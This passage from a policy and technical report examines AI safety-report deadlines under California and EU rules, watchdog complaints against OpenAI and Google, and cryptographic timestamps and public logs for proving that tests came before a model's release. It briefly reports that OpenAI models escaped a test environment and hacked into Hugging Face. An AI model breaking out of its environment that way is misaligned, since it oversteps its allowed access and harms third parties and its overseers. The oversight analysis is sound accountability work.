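Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update the report after release when something materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable, such as new tools, further training or a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version. Each update includes a changelog with a version number, the date, and what changed and why. Signatories also keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on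 the market. California's five-year rule covers only redacted information.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California. The AI Office may not have enough staff to use this power. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led the drafting of the chapter praised the office's staff but warned that there were too few of them, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

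### One release in California, New York and the EU

Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and releases a new frontier model in the United States and Europe on Monday 1 March 2027. Six weeks later, the developer gives the model new tools that make it much more capable.

| Date in 2027 | What the developer does | California, with New York in parallel | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Gives outside evaluators access | No report due, because the access is for evaluation | No report due |
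| 15 February | Continues testing | Nothing due | Last day to have approved its framework |
| 26 February | Decides to release | Nothing due | Full assessment and Model Report must be complete before launch |
| 1 March | Releases the model | Report must be online by the moment of release | Full report due, or an interim report if the AI Office accepts a delay |
| 22 March | Sells the model as usual | Nothing due | Last day for a delayed full report |
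| 9 April | Approves the report on the version with new tools | Nothing due | Assessment and updated report must be complete before the new version goes out |
| 12 April | Releases the new version | New report due if the version is "substantially modified" | No further filing due that day |
| 16 April | Files the updated report | Nothing due | Last day for the updated report, five business days after approval |
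| Mid-October | Still sells the model as one of its best | Nothing due | Next six-monthly update due, unless an exception applies |

The public in California would see a summary of the first assessment on 1 March, while the AI Office might not see the full results until 22 March. The AI Office could also receive the April update four days after customers started using the new version. If the developer delayed the European release until May, it would not have to send the AI Office a Model Report until then, but it would still have to publish in California on 1 March.

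Suppose the developer finished its biological-weapons tests late, on 10 March. This would breach the Code, which requires the full assessment before launch. It would also breach California law if the developer's framework required the tests before release, or if its report falsely implied that they had been done. But the developer could add the results to its delayed EU filing on 22 March without mentioning that the tests were late, and the filing would not necessarily reveal it.

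### Publication as evidence

A duty to publish by the day of release is useful mainly because a report published by then, and the results in it, must already exist. An outsider can therefore rule out that the developer ran those particular tests afterwards. This reasoning fails if someone changed the page later. Google put its May 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the same address as the April one, so a reader who opened the file in June could have thought the severe-risk results were in the original.

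Web archives offer a partial check on when a report was published. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine copies web pages and timestamps each copy. If it copied a system card at 18:00 on 1 March, the card was online by then, though it may have gone up earlier. If a second copy from 20 March differs, someone edited the page between those dates. The archive may not visit a given page for weeks, and it sometimes fails to save files or pages that load their text through scripts. However, anyone can ask it to copy a page, so a journalist who does this on launch day creates evidence that the developer doesn't control.

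Commercial trackers do something similar. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated copies of OpenAI's web page about its framework, each with a hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents do. Its copies from just after midnight on 2 September and 4 September 2026 have different hashes, so the page changed between those times. OpenAI had made a minor edit, replacing a link to an article about a security incident with a link to its safety overview of a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashes show only that something changed, so a person still has to compare the two versions to judge whether the change matters.

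Developers also publish their own change logs. OpenAI has a page for changes to its GPT-5.6 preview system card. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and EU rules, commits OpenAI to listing and justifying material changes to the framework within 30 days. A change log makes edits much easier to follow, but the developer writes it, so a reader can only catch an omission by comparing the log with copies of the document that someone else kept.

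The 30 days match the limit in SB 53. Under that limit, a developer could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rules the same day, and not publish those rules until 31 March. In the meantime, outsiders would be checking the release against a framework that no longer applied. The law requires the developer to justify the change, but only when it publishes the new rules.

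### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project's website, Watchtower, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The group's 2026 complaint about Google concerns timing. Its two main complaints against OpenAI that year, in February and September, concern missing safeguards and missing content.

Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer before it answers, on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about this, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had run further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe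 to launch. A week after that update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that people used it for seven days before its card appeared. If so, Google probably missed California's deadline. The evidence is circumstantial, since a model can also improve on puzzles when it has more time to reason. Google could have weakened the suspicion by dating its additional evaluations and publishing the results, but it didn't do so in the replies that Gallagher reports.

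The February complaint against OpenAI was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, which the company did as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time required safeguards against such models' own deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

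OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were only meant for models that could also work independently for long periods, which its tests and internal safety advisers had found GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher adds that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

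OpenAI published this system card with the model, so the report was on time. The dispute is over what the framework required before release, and OpenAI explained its interpretation in the same card that announced the result. A dated clarification published a month earlier would have been more convincing, because there would have been less reason to suspect the company of fitting the rule to the model.

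In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new complaint concerned the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's new framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It defines three risk tiers for every category except manipulation. The system cards for the three releases gave no tiers and, according to the Midas Project, did not assess loss of control.

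OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the "foundation" of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. It said the newer framework explains how those practices fit particular regulations.

Forlini describes the framework as a promise to assign every new model a tier in each category, but OpenAI wrote only that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also calls its approach to manipulation and most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so a missing tier may not be a violation. The missing loss-of-control assessment is harder to defend, because OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of loss-of-control harms, and SB 53 requires it to summarise such assessments and their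 results by the day of release. OpenAI's best defence may be that the Preparedness Framework covers AI systems that improve themselves, which is one part of the loss-of-control category.

Missing content in a report can also hide whether an assessment was done before release. Astra's system card would look the same whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and left out the results, making the report incomplete, or had released Astra before assessing that risk.

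California has not publicly ruled on these complaints. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office opened a formal investigation in August, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of September, it announced that it had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena and was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

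California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the hack.

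The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. California's unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so it could still rely on a breach of SB 53. But the complaint mainly alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about them. The July attack happened during internal testing, before SB 53 would have required any report on the experimental models involved.

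The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies being uncooperative and says it has engaged constructively with his office. The UK regulator could read successive versions of the assessment for Snap's chatbot, but if Bonta's account is right, even an official with subpoena power may struggle to get the internal records that would show when a developer did its tests.

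## Timestamps and public logs that fix when a document existed

On the day it finishes an assessment, a developer can create evidence of the date without publishing anything confidential. It computes a hash of the file, has an independent service date and sign the hash, and enters the hash in a public log. Once the developer publishes the file, anyone can check that it matches the hash. Engineers already use these tools to protect websites and software packages.

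### From a file to a proof

Take the developer in the earlier example, which releases a model on 1 March 2027 and sends its full Model Report to the EU's AI Office on 22 March. It could prove in five steps that it had written the report before the launch:

1. On 26 February, its staff generate a random value r of 32 bytes, put it in front of the report d, and compute the hash c = H(r ‖ d). H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which always gives a result of 32 bytes, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.
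2. They send c to a timestamp service, which adds the time t and returns a signed token, Sign(c, t). This token is a trusted timestamp.
3. They enter c in a transparency log, a public record to which people can add entries but from which nobody can remove or change one undetected. The log returns a receipt for the entry.
4. On 1 March, the company releases the model.
5. On 22 March, it hands over d, r, the token and the receipt. The AI Office computes H(r ‖ d), checks that the result equals c, verifies the token and the receipt, and confirms that t is earlier than the release.

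If staff had slipped in the results of biological-weapons tests from 10 March, the recomputed hash would not equal c.

The value c is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the content of a document without revealing it. It fixes the content because nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, a property that *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) requires of the hash function. It hides the content because of r. Without r, if a file contained only "pass" or "fail" for each of three risks, an outsider could hash all eight possible files and find the match. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* rejects plain hashes of email addresses for the same reason. With r in front of the file, the outsider would also have to guess one of 2^256 random values.

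*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) defines RFC 3161, the usual format for trusted timestamps. The timestamping service receives only a hash of the report, not the report itself. It must use a trustworthy source of time, give each timestamp token a unique serial number, and leave the customer's name out of the token.

### If the timestamp service cheats

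A service that colludes with a developer could sign a token in March and date it February. A thief who stole the service's signing key could do the same, and Adams and colleagues warn that after such a theft nobody can trust any token signed with that key. They suggest that the service keep a record of every token it issues, which may help separate real tokens from back-dated ones, or that customers get tokens from two services.

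Haber and Stornetta had already proposed a way to restrain even a single dishonest service. It links each certificate to the one before. For the nth request, the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here yₙ is the hash the customer submitted, IDₙ identifies the customer, and Lₙ contains data from the previous certificate. The service also tells each customer who came next.

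If the developer asks on 10 March for a certificate dated 26 February, the service would have to insert it between two certificates it issued on 26 February. But the later of the two already contains data from the earlier one, and another customer holds that later certificate. A sceptic can ask that customer for a copy. The remaining attack is to forge a whole chain of certificates, longer than even the most suspicious checker would follow.

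Publishing the chain's latest hash makes that attack much harder, because a fake chain would have to lead to a hash already made public. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995, and shows Haber in 2018 with the chain's then-current hash circled in The New York Times. Libraries keep newspapers in many places, so nobody could quietly replace every copy.

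Haber and Stornetta also described a method that needs no central service. The document's hash determines which k people from a public directory must date and sign it. If a fraction ε of the people in the directory would cheat, a developer has to try about (1/ε)^k hashes to find one that selects only people who would cheat. If one person in ten would cheat and ten must sign, that is ten billion tries. The developer can get a new hash by changing r, and a modern graphics card computes ten billion hashes in seconds. Requiring thirty signers would raise the number of tries to 10^30, which is too many to compute.

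A developer can use Bitcoin instead of a newspaper. Bitcoin is a public ledger with copies all over the world, and rewriting an old block would mean redoing an enormous amount of computation. *OpenTimestamps Announcement* (Todd) presents a free tool that combines any number of hashes into one Bitcoin transaction and removes the need for a trusted authority. The dates are less precise, though, because the "miners" who add blocks to the ledger write the times themselves, and Bitcoin's rules allow errors of up to about two hours. In *Interpreting nTime for the purpose of Bitcoin-attested timestamps*, Todd (2016) asked other developers to review a scheme for using these times as evidence that a message existed before a given moment. The times would be precise enough for a report sealed three days before a launch, but not for one sealed an hour before. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026),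 a draft internet specification, points out that a developer can also use both methods.

All of this evidence becomes less reliable over time, because signing keys expire and mathematicians find weaknesses in hash functions. This matters because signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must keep evaluation records for at least ten years. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solve this by using a newer method to timestamp both the document and its old certificate before the old method fails. Haber and Stornetta had earlier suggested renewing the certificate alone, but that fails if someone learns to make two files with the same hash, because the renewed certificate would then fit both.

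### How a public log works

Timestamp tokens are private, so a developer can collect as many as it likes and show only the ones that suit it. With a public log, outsiders can count the entries.

The best-known logs hold the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify how they work. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps going until one hash, the root, is left:

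leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. This structure is called a Merkle tree. Changing any entry changes the root, which the operator signs and publishes along with the number of entries.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log without requiring anyone to download the rest. Suppose the log has eight entries and the developer's is the third. Write h₃ for the hash of entry 3, h₃₄ for the node above entries 3 and 4, and so on. The developer supplies three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The checker then computes

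h₃ = H(0x00 ‖ entry 3)

h₃₄ = H(0x01 ‖ h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the signed root. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 2^30 entries, just over a billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. With a simple chain, as Bayer and colleagues note, the checker might have to go through every certificate between the document and the nearest one it trusts.

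A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the log had four entries on 26 February, with root h₁₂₃₄, and has eight on 1 March. The operator supplies h₅₆₇₈, the hash covering the four new entries. Anyone who saved the old root computes H(0x01 ‖ h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈), and if this equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes need a few more hashes, up to a maximum of log₂ n + 1, rounded up, for a log of n entries. For 2^30 entries the limit is 31 hashes, or 992 bytes.

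Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that these proofs do not stop a dishonest operator from showing different versions of the log to different people. In March, the operator could build a second version with a back-dated entry and show it only to the regulator, while everyone else still sees the original.

Independent witnesses make this much harder. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but several are needed to show that everyone sees the same log. If readers accept a root only when 10 of 15 witnesses have signed it, two conflicting versions would need 20 signatures in total, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both.

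That arithmetic helps only if the witnesses are independent. The network that Transparency.dev describes has 15 purpose-built devices kept by custodians in different places, but a single Google team operates the network. Google is also an AI developer, so a log of AI safety reports would need witnesses run by other organizations. According to Transparency.dev, Google's own cloud-based witnesses were running only in a test version in 2026 while the team prepared the production version.

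A developer could use Rekor, an existing log run by the open-source project Sigstore. It records signatures on software and accepts a signed hash of any file. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* describes a redesign that no longer returns a signed time with each entry, so a developer needs a separate timestamp. The new version also has no search index, so a journalist looking for every entry by one company would have to scan the log. Sigstore has promised to build in witnesses "soon".

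Merkle trees also help with confidential passages. California lets developers redact their reports, and a redacted report has a different hash from the original. Instead of hashing the whole report, a developer could hash each section with its own random value, build a tree from the results and timestamp the root. It could later publish the sections that aren't confidential and give only the hashes of the others. Readers could then verify the published sections and see how many were withheld.

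### The earliest and latest possible dates

A timestamp of 26 February proves that a file existed by that date. The file could still be from the previous November and describe an older version of the model. Haber and Stornetta state that a timestamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document.

To show that an assessment preceded a release, a developer needs a "no later than" bound on when the document was created. It also needs a "no earlier than" bound if outsiders suspect it of recycling old results, or if it has to show that a test came after something else, such as the choice of a pass mark.

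Bayer and colleagues state the principle behind both bounds. To prove that a document came before a certain moment, its author must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe, such as a log entry. To prove that it came after a certain moment, the author must include something that nobody could have predicted, as a kidnapper does by photographing a hostage with that day's newspaper. A public random value b, such as the hash of the newest Bitcoin block, can serve as the newspaper. The developer computes

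c = H(r ‖ b ‖ d).

If b first appeared at time t₀ and the timestamp gives t₁, then somebody put the sealed file together between t₀ and t₁.

But this dates only the file, because staff could paste a fresh b into an old report and the hash would still be valid. b dates the test itself only if it affects the test. In a hacking evaluation, for example, a public program could use b to generate the passwords and layout of the practice network. If b appeared on 10 February and the developer sealed the full transcripts on 26 February, the test ran between those dates. A developer that wanted to reuse an old transcript would have to falsify it, which is much more serious than leaving out a date.

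### Sealing every possible result

A developer can cheat even when the cryptography works perfectly. Suppose it has to assess a model for three risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Before running any tests, it writes eight reports, one for each combination of pass and fail (2 × 2 × 2), and seals and timestamps them all. It then releases the model, runs the tests, and opens only the report that matches the results, which has a genuine timestamp from before the release.

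Requiring scores instead of a pass or fail does little to stop a developer from preparing every possible report in advance. If each of the three tests has 520 questions, there are 521 possible scores on each and about 141 million possible reports. A computer could write and hash them all in minutes. Requiring the developer to seal the model's raw answers along with the report works better, because nobody can write thousands of pages of answers in advance and expect them to match the model's.

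Timestamps alone can't reveal that a developer timestamped eight reports and later disclosed only one. RFC 3161 tokens don't name the customer, and OpenTimestamps could place all eight hashes under a single Bitcoin transaction. A public log would expose the practice if each model got one numbered entry under the developer's name and only that entry counted. The entry would have to be the hash of a single complete file, since otherwise it could be the root of a hash tree covering all eight reports. Corrections would get new entries that refer back to the original. Anyone who checked the log could then easily see seven surplus entries for one model.

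*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, a standard published in 2026 by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, provides most of the mechanisms needed. Whoever makes an entry signs it and gives it a subject label, so that readers can collect every entry about the same product. Somebody still has to check the labels, because a developer could make eight entries under eight code names and decide after the tests which name belonged to the released model. To rule this out, each entry would also have to contain a hash of the model's weights.

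A simpler way to cheat is to leave an unfavourable report sealed. In Kaur's example, a model with one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts had a 59% chance of passing. A developer that runs the test three times with fresh prompts has a 1 − 0.41³, or about 93%, chance of at least one clean result. If it seals all three results and opens only a clean one, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

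So the developer must also be required to open every entry about a model by a fixed date, such as the day of release, and readers should count an unopened entry as a failed test. Valsorda points out, about keys in a log, that losing the original looks exactly like refusing to show it. Although this rule may seem harsh on a company that has honestly lost a file, a more lenient one would encourage developers to lose files.

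*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. Its protocol fixes the thresholds, methods and number of audits beforehand. Starting an audit uses up part of a preset error allowance, even if nobody finishes it. Ledgers that an independent party anchors in advance would reveal any starts missing from the record. The protocol is not a safety standard, and so far the researchers have run the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, but its way of counting audits would suit safety tests well.

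A developer could also seal an empty draft. The hash of a blank page looks no different from the hash of a 200-page assessment, and neither the timestamp service nor the witnesses read the document. The duty to open the sealed file would expose a blank page, but only after the release. A half-finished draft is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer seals ten pages on 26 February, publishes 200 pages in April and says that the sealed version had "the same conclusions". The timestamp proves only that the ten pages existed before the release. If the public needs to know before the release that the file is a real assessment, someone outside the company has to read it.

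All these remedies depend on people checking. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency makes dishonest signers accountable but doesn't stop them, and Valsorda considers a log useless if nobody monitors it. For AI safety reports, journalists, watchdogs such as the Midas Project, and regulators would do the checking, but only regulators could penalise a developer for leaving an entry unopened.

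### Sealing the pass mark before the test

A developer can seal its plan as well as its results, much as psychologists preregister experiments and medical researchers register clinical trials. The developer then can't lower the pass mark after seeing a disappointing score.

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small open format for such plans. Its author, Cüneyt Öztürk, describes it in a funding appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. Before a run, the developer fills in nine fields, including the metric, threshold, dataset and random seed. The software hashes the file with SHA-256 and gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for the hash, which the developer can also enter in Rekor. After the run, anyone can check the plan offline and get a result of PASS, FAIL or TAMPERED.

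The PyPI page for *falsify-inspect*, an add-on to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a developer sealing a claim with a hash. The claim is that a named version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet will refuse at least 95% of 500 requests from a set of harmful prompts, with a random seed of 42. The check returns a pass if the model refuses 96% and a fail if it refuses 93%. If someone has changed the threshold to 90% after sealing, the hash no longer matches and the check reports tampering.

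In the example, the prompts and the seed are known in advance, so the developer could run the test in January, see a score of 96%, and seal a threshold of 95% in February. The timestamp would be genuine, but the plan would have come after the result. Öztürk acknowledges that PRML cannot yet tie a sealed plan to evidence from the run itself and calls this the main remaining technical gap.

A public random value would close part of it. The sealed plan could say that the seed will be the hash of the first Bitcoin block after noon on 10 February. The complete sequence would then look like this:

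| Date in 2027 | Step | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Developer seals and timestamps the plan | The pass mark existed by 1 February |
| 10 February | Public random value appears and sets the test questions | Nobody could have run this exact test earlier |
| 26 February | Developer seals and timestamps the raw results | The results existed by 26 February |
| 1 March | Developer releases the model and opens both files | The pass mark came before the test, and the test before the release |

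The developer could still test the model on other questions in January and choose a pass mark it knew the model would reach, but once the plan is open, outsiders can judge whether that mark was too easy. PRML also doesn't require anyone to publish every plan they seal, so developers should have the same duty to open sealed plans as sealed reports.

In late August 2026, Öztürk described its adoption as "close to zero", with no outside funding and no completed paid pilot. The practice it supports is also rare. Öztürk read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI systems, which asks participants to publish their pass marks. A reader could work out the passing rule in only three, and only one gave an explicit number. Evaluation Cards, a separate project, has a preregistration field in its records of 635 benchmarks, and Öztürk reports that it was filled in for 0.0%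 of them.

One assurance firm told Öztürk that its managed assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. This objection is fair when the client trusts the firm, but weaker for the public, which can see neither the plan nor its date.

Öztürk has said that PRML will go into maintenance mode unless somebody starts to rely on it or pay for it by 1 February 2027. The funding page originally gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and a narrower test of success. Öztürk later corrected the page, explaining that an internal record already contained both changes. Outsiders cannot check that explanation, but a timestamped copy of the record would have let them.

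### Legal weight in the EU

Under Article 41 of the EU's regulation on electronic identification, which *Trust Services* reproduces, a court may not reject a timestamp as evidence just because it is electronic or not "qualified". If the timestamp is qualified, the court also presumes that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has altered the data, so anyone who disputes the date has to prove that it is wrong. This presumption applies throughout the EU, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

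To issue qualified timestamps, a company must be officially approved as a trust service provider and meet technical requirements, to which the European Commission added rules on time sources in 2025. An entry in Bitcoin or Rekor is admissible but does not carry the legal presumption that a qualified timestamp does. Sorge and Leicht (2022) suggest that blockchains can to some extent serve the same purpose as electronic timestamps. It would be sensible for a developer in the EU to get a qualified timestamp for its legal effect and a log entry so that outsiders can count the developer's reports.

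The presumption could matter under the EU's Code of Practice if the AI Office suspected that a developer had written its delayed Model Report after launch. A qualified timestamp from before launch would shift the burden of proof to the AI Office.

### Use by AI developers

No large AI developer is known to seal its safety assessments in this way. The UK AI Security Institute lists the PRML add-on in a catalogue of extensions to its testing software, but this doesn't mean the institute or any developer uses it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes going much further by requiring AI systems to have a licence for each use, backed by a hashed and timestamped bundle of model cards, test results and other evidence.

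Neither cost nor technical difficulty explains why developers don't do this. OpenTimestamps is free and takes about a second. Software publishers use public logs so routinely that the PRML add-on's own entry in Sigstore's log is number 1,553,481,161.

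## Proving that the tested model is the released model

A developer can prove when it wrote a report without proving which model the report describes. Suppose the developer in the earlier example seals its report on 26 February 2027 and releases the model on 1 March. It ran the tests on a checkpoint from 10 February and then trained the model for another two weeks. Every hash and timestamp is valid, but nobody has tested the version that was released.

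### How the two models come to differ

Tests for severe risks can take weeks, so a developer may start them before training ends. xAI's outside testers, for example, worked on an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. Further training can make a model better at hacking or teach it to refuse harmful requests more often, so the released version may be more or less dangerous than the tested one.

A developer can also change its product without touching the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Most products combine a model with a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) and filters that block some requests and answers. Switching off a filter for questions about pathogens, for example, would raise the risk without changing the weights. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) list other parts that a provider can change, such as the model's tools, the computing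 power it may use for each answer, and the rules that decide which model handles a request. They call an undisclosed change a silent update if it materially affects what users experience.

Model names can hide changes too. Programmers whose software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API often ask for the model by an alias, a name that the provider points at whichever version it currently recommends. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, so two researchers who tested "deepseek-chat" a year apart would have tested different models. Google and Anthropic also offer aliases that move to newer versions, and both explain this in their documentation. A snapshot identifier instead names one fixed version.

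The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI, which runs other developers' models, discloses that it serves OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while its competitor Groq doesn't disclose its format for that model.

### What nine companies let outsiders check

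Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which run models for customers, including Amazon's Bedrock and Azure. They wrote 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs and safety reports, with four more for the hosts, and fixed the scoring rules before they began. One rater answered the questions from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

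The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum of 37. Two have no comparable chatbot and could earn only 35 points, so averaging the nine percentages instead gives 45.0%. OpenAI earned the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Six of the seven hosts met three of the four host criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the rater looked for | Companies, out of nine |
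|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results given as numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms that allow outsiders to benchmark the model | 3 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A link from the served model to its evaluation that outsiders can check | 0 |

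Most of these companies publish a lot about their tests but very little that links those tests to the released model. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives detailed scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which snapshot produced each score.

Anthropic came closest to proving that the model it tested is the one it released. It says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, and it gives its newer models identifiers that don't change. But some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but it means that not every figure describes the model customers use. Customers also have only Anthropic's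 word that the API runs the snapshot it names.

Outsiders know even less about the chatbots through which most people use these models. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses, so a regulator that tests the API may be testing a different version from the one in the chatbot.

Outsiders can try to detect a swap by sending the same prompts repeatedly and looking for changes in the answers, but six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage in the study, bans benchmarking outright. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among the concerns.

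The study measures what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company swapped its models. Only one person did the scoring, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed. Access to Meta's API was restricted for part of the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. The paper gives the number of companies that document changes in a model's behaviour as three in one place and four in another.

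The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. Under the scoring rules, an outsider must be able to use public information to connect the model in the API to a published evaluation, and Claude Opus 4.7 arguably meets that standard. Abraham and Bucknall also require a way to verify that the company is running the model it names. They searched documentation and archived pages for a counterexample and found none, so the zero is probably correct on their stricter reading.

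### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 shows how confusion over a model's identity can affect a safety claim. Google first told the Midas Project that its Gemini 3 Pro evaluations covered the upgrade, and later said that it had run more evaluations. Gallagher inferred that the upgrade actually ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, makes that inference much stronger. In it, the company wrote that it was releasing "the upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think update. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, concludes that the upgraded Deep Think was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. He reports that Google corrected its first statement, then took the position that its framework did not require a new assessment, but that it had done extra testing anyway and would share it soon.

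The first reply may have been an honest mistake. In November 2025, Google DeepMind described Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro, so the reply would have been correct for the original version. Google also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so the spokesperson may have been speaking loosely. But evaluations of the older model could not show what the newer one was able to do.

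Google's second position depends on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force at the time. The framework calls for a new assessment when performance increases materially, but lets the company skip steps where an earlier assessment is "still appropriate". Google itself decides whether each condition is met. Deep Think scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on abstract puzzles, which looks like a material increase, although skill at puzzles is only indirect evidence of skill at building weapons or breaking into networks.

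Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), issued for the Deep Think upgrade, covers reasoning, mathematics, coding and science but contains no safety results. The previous generation of Deep Think had its own model card.

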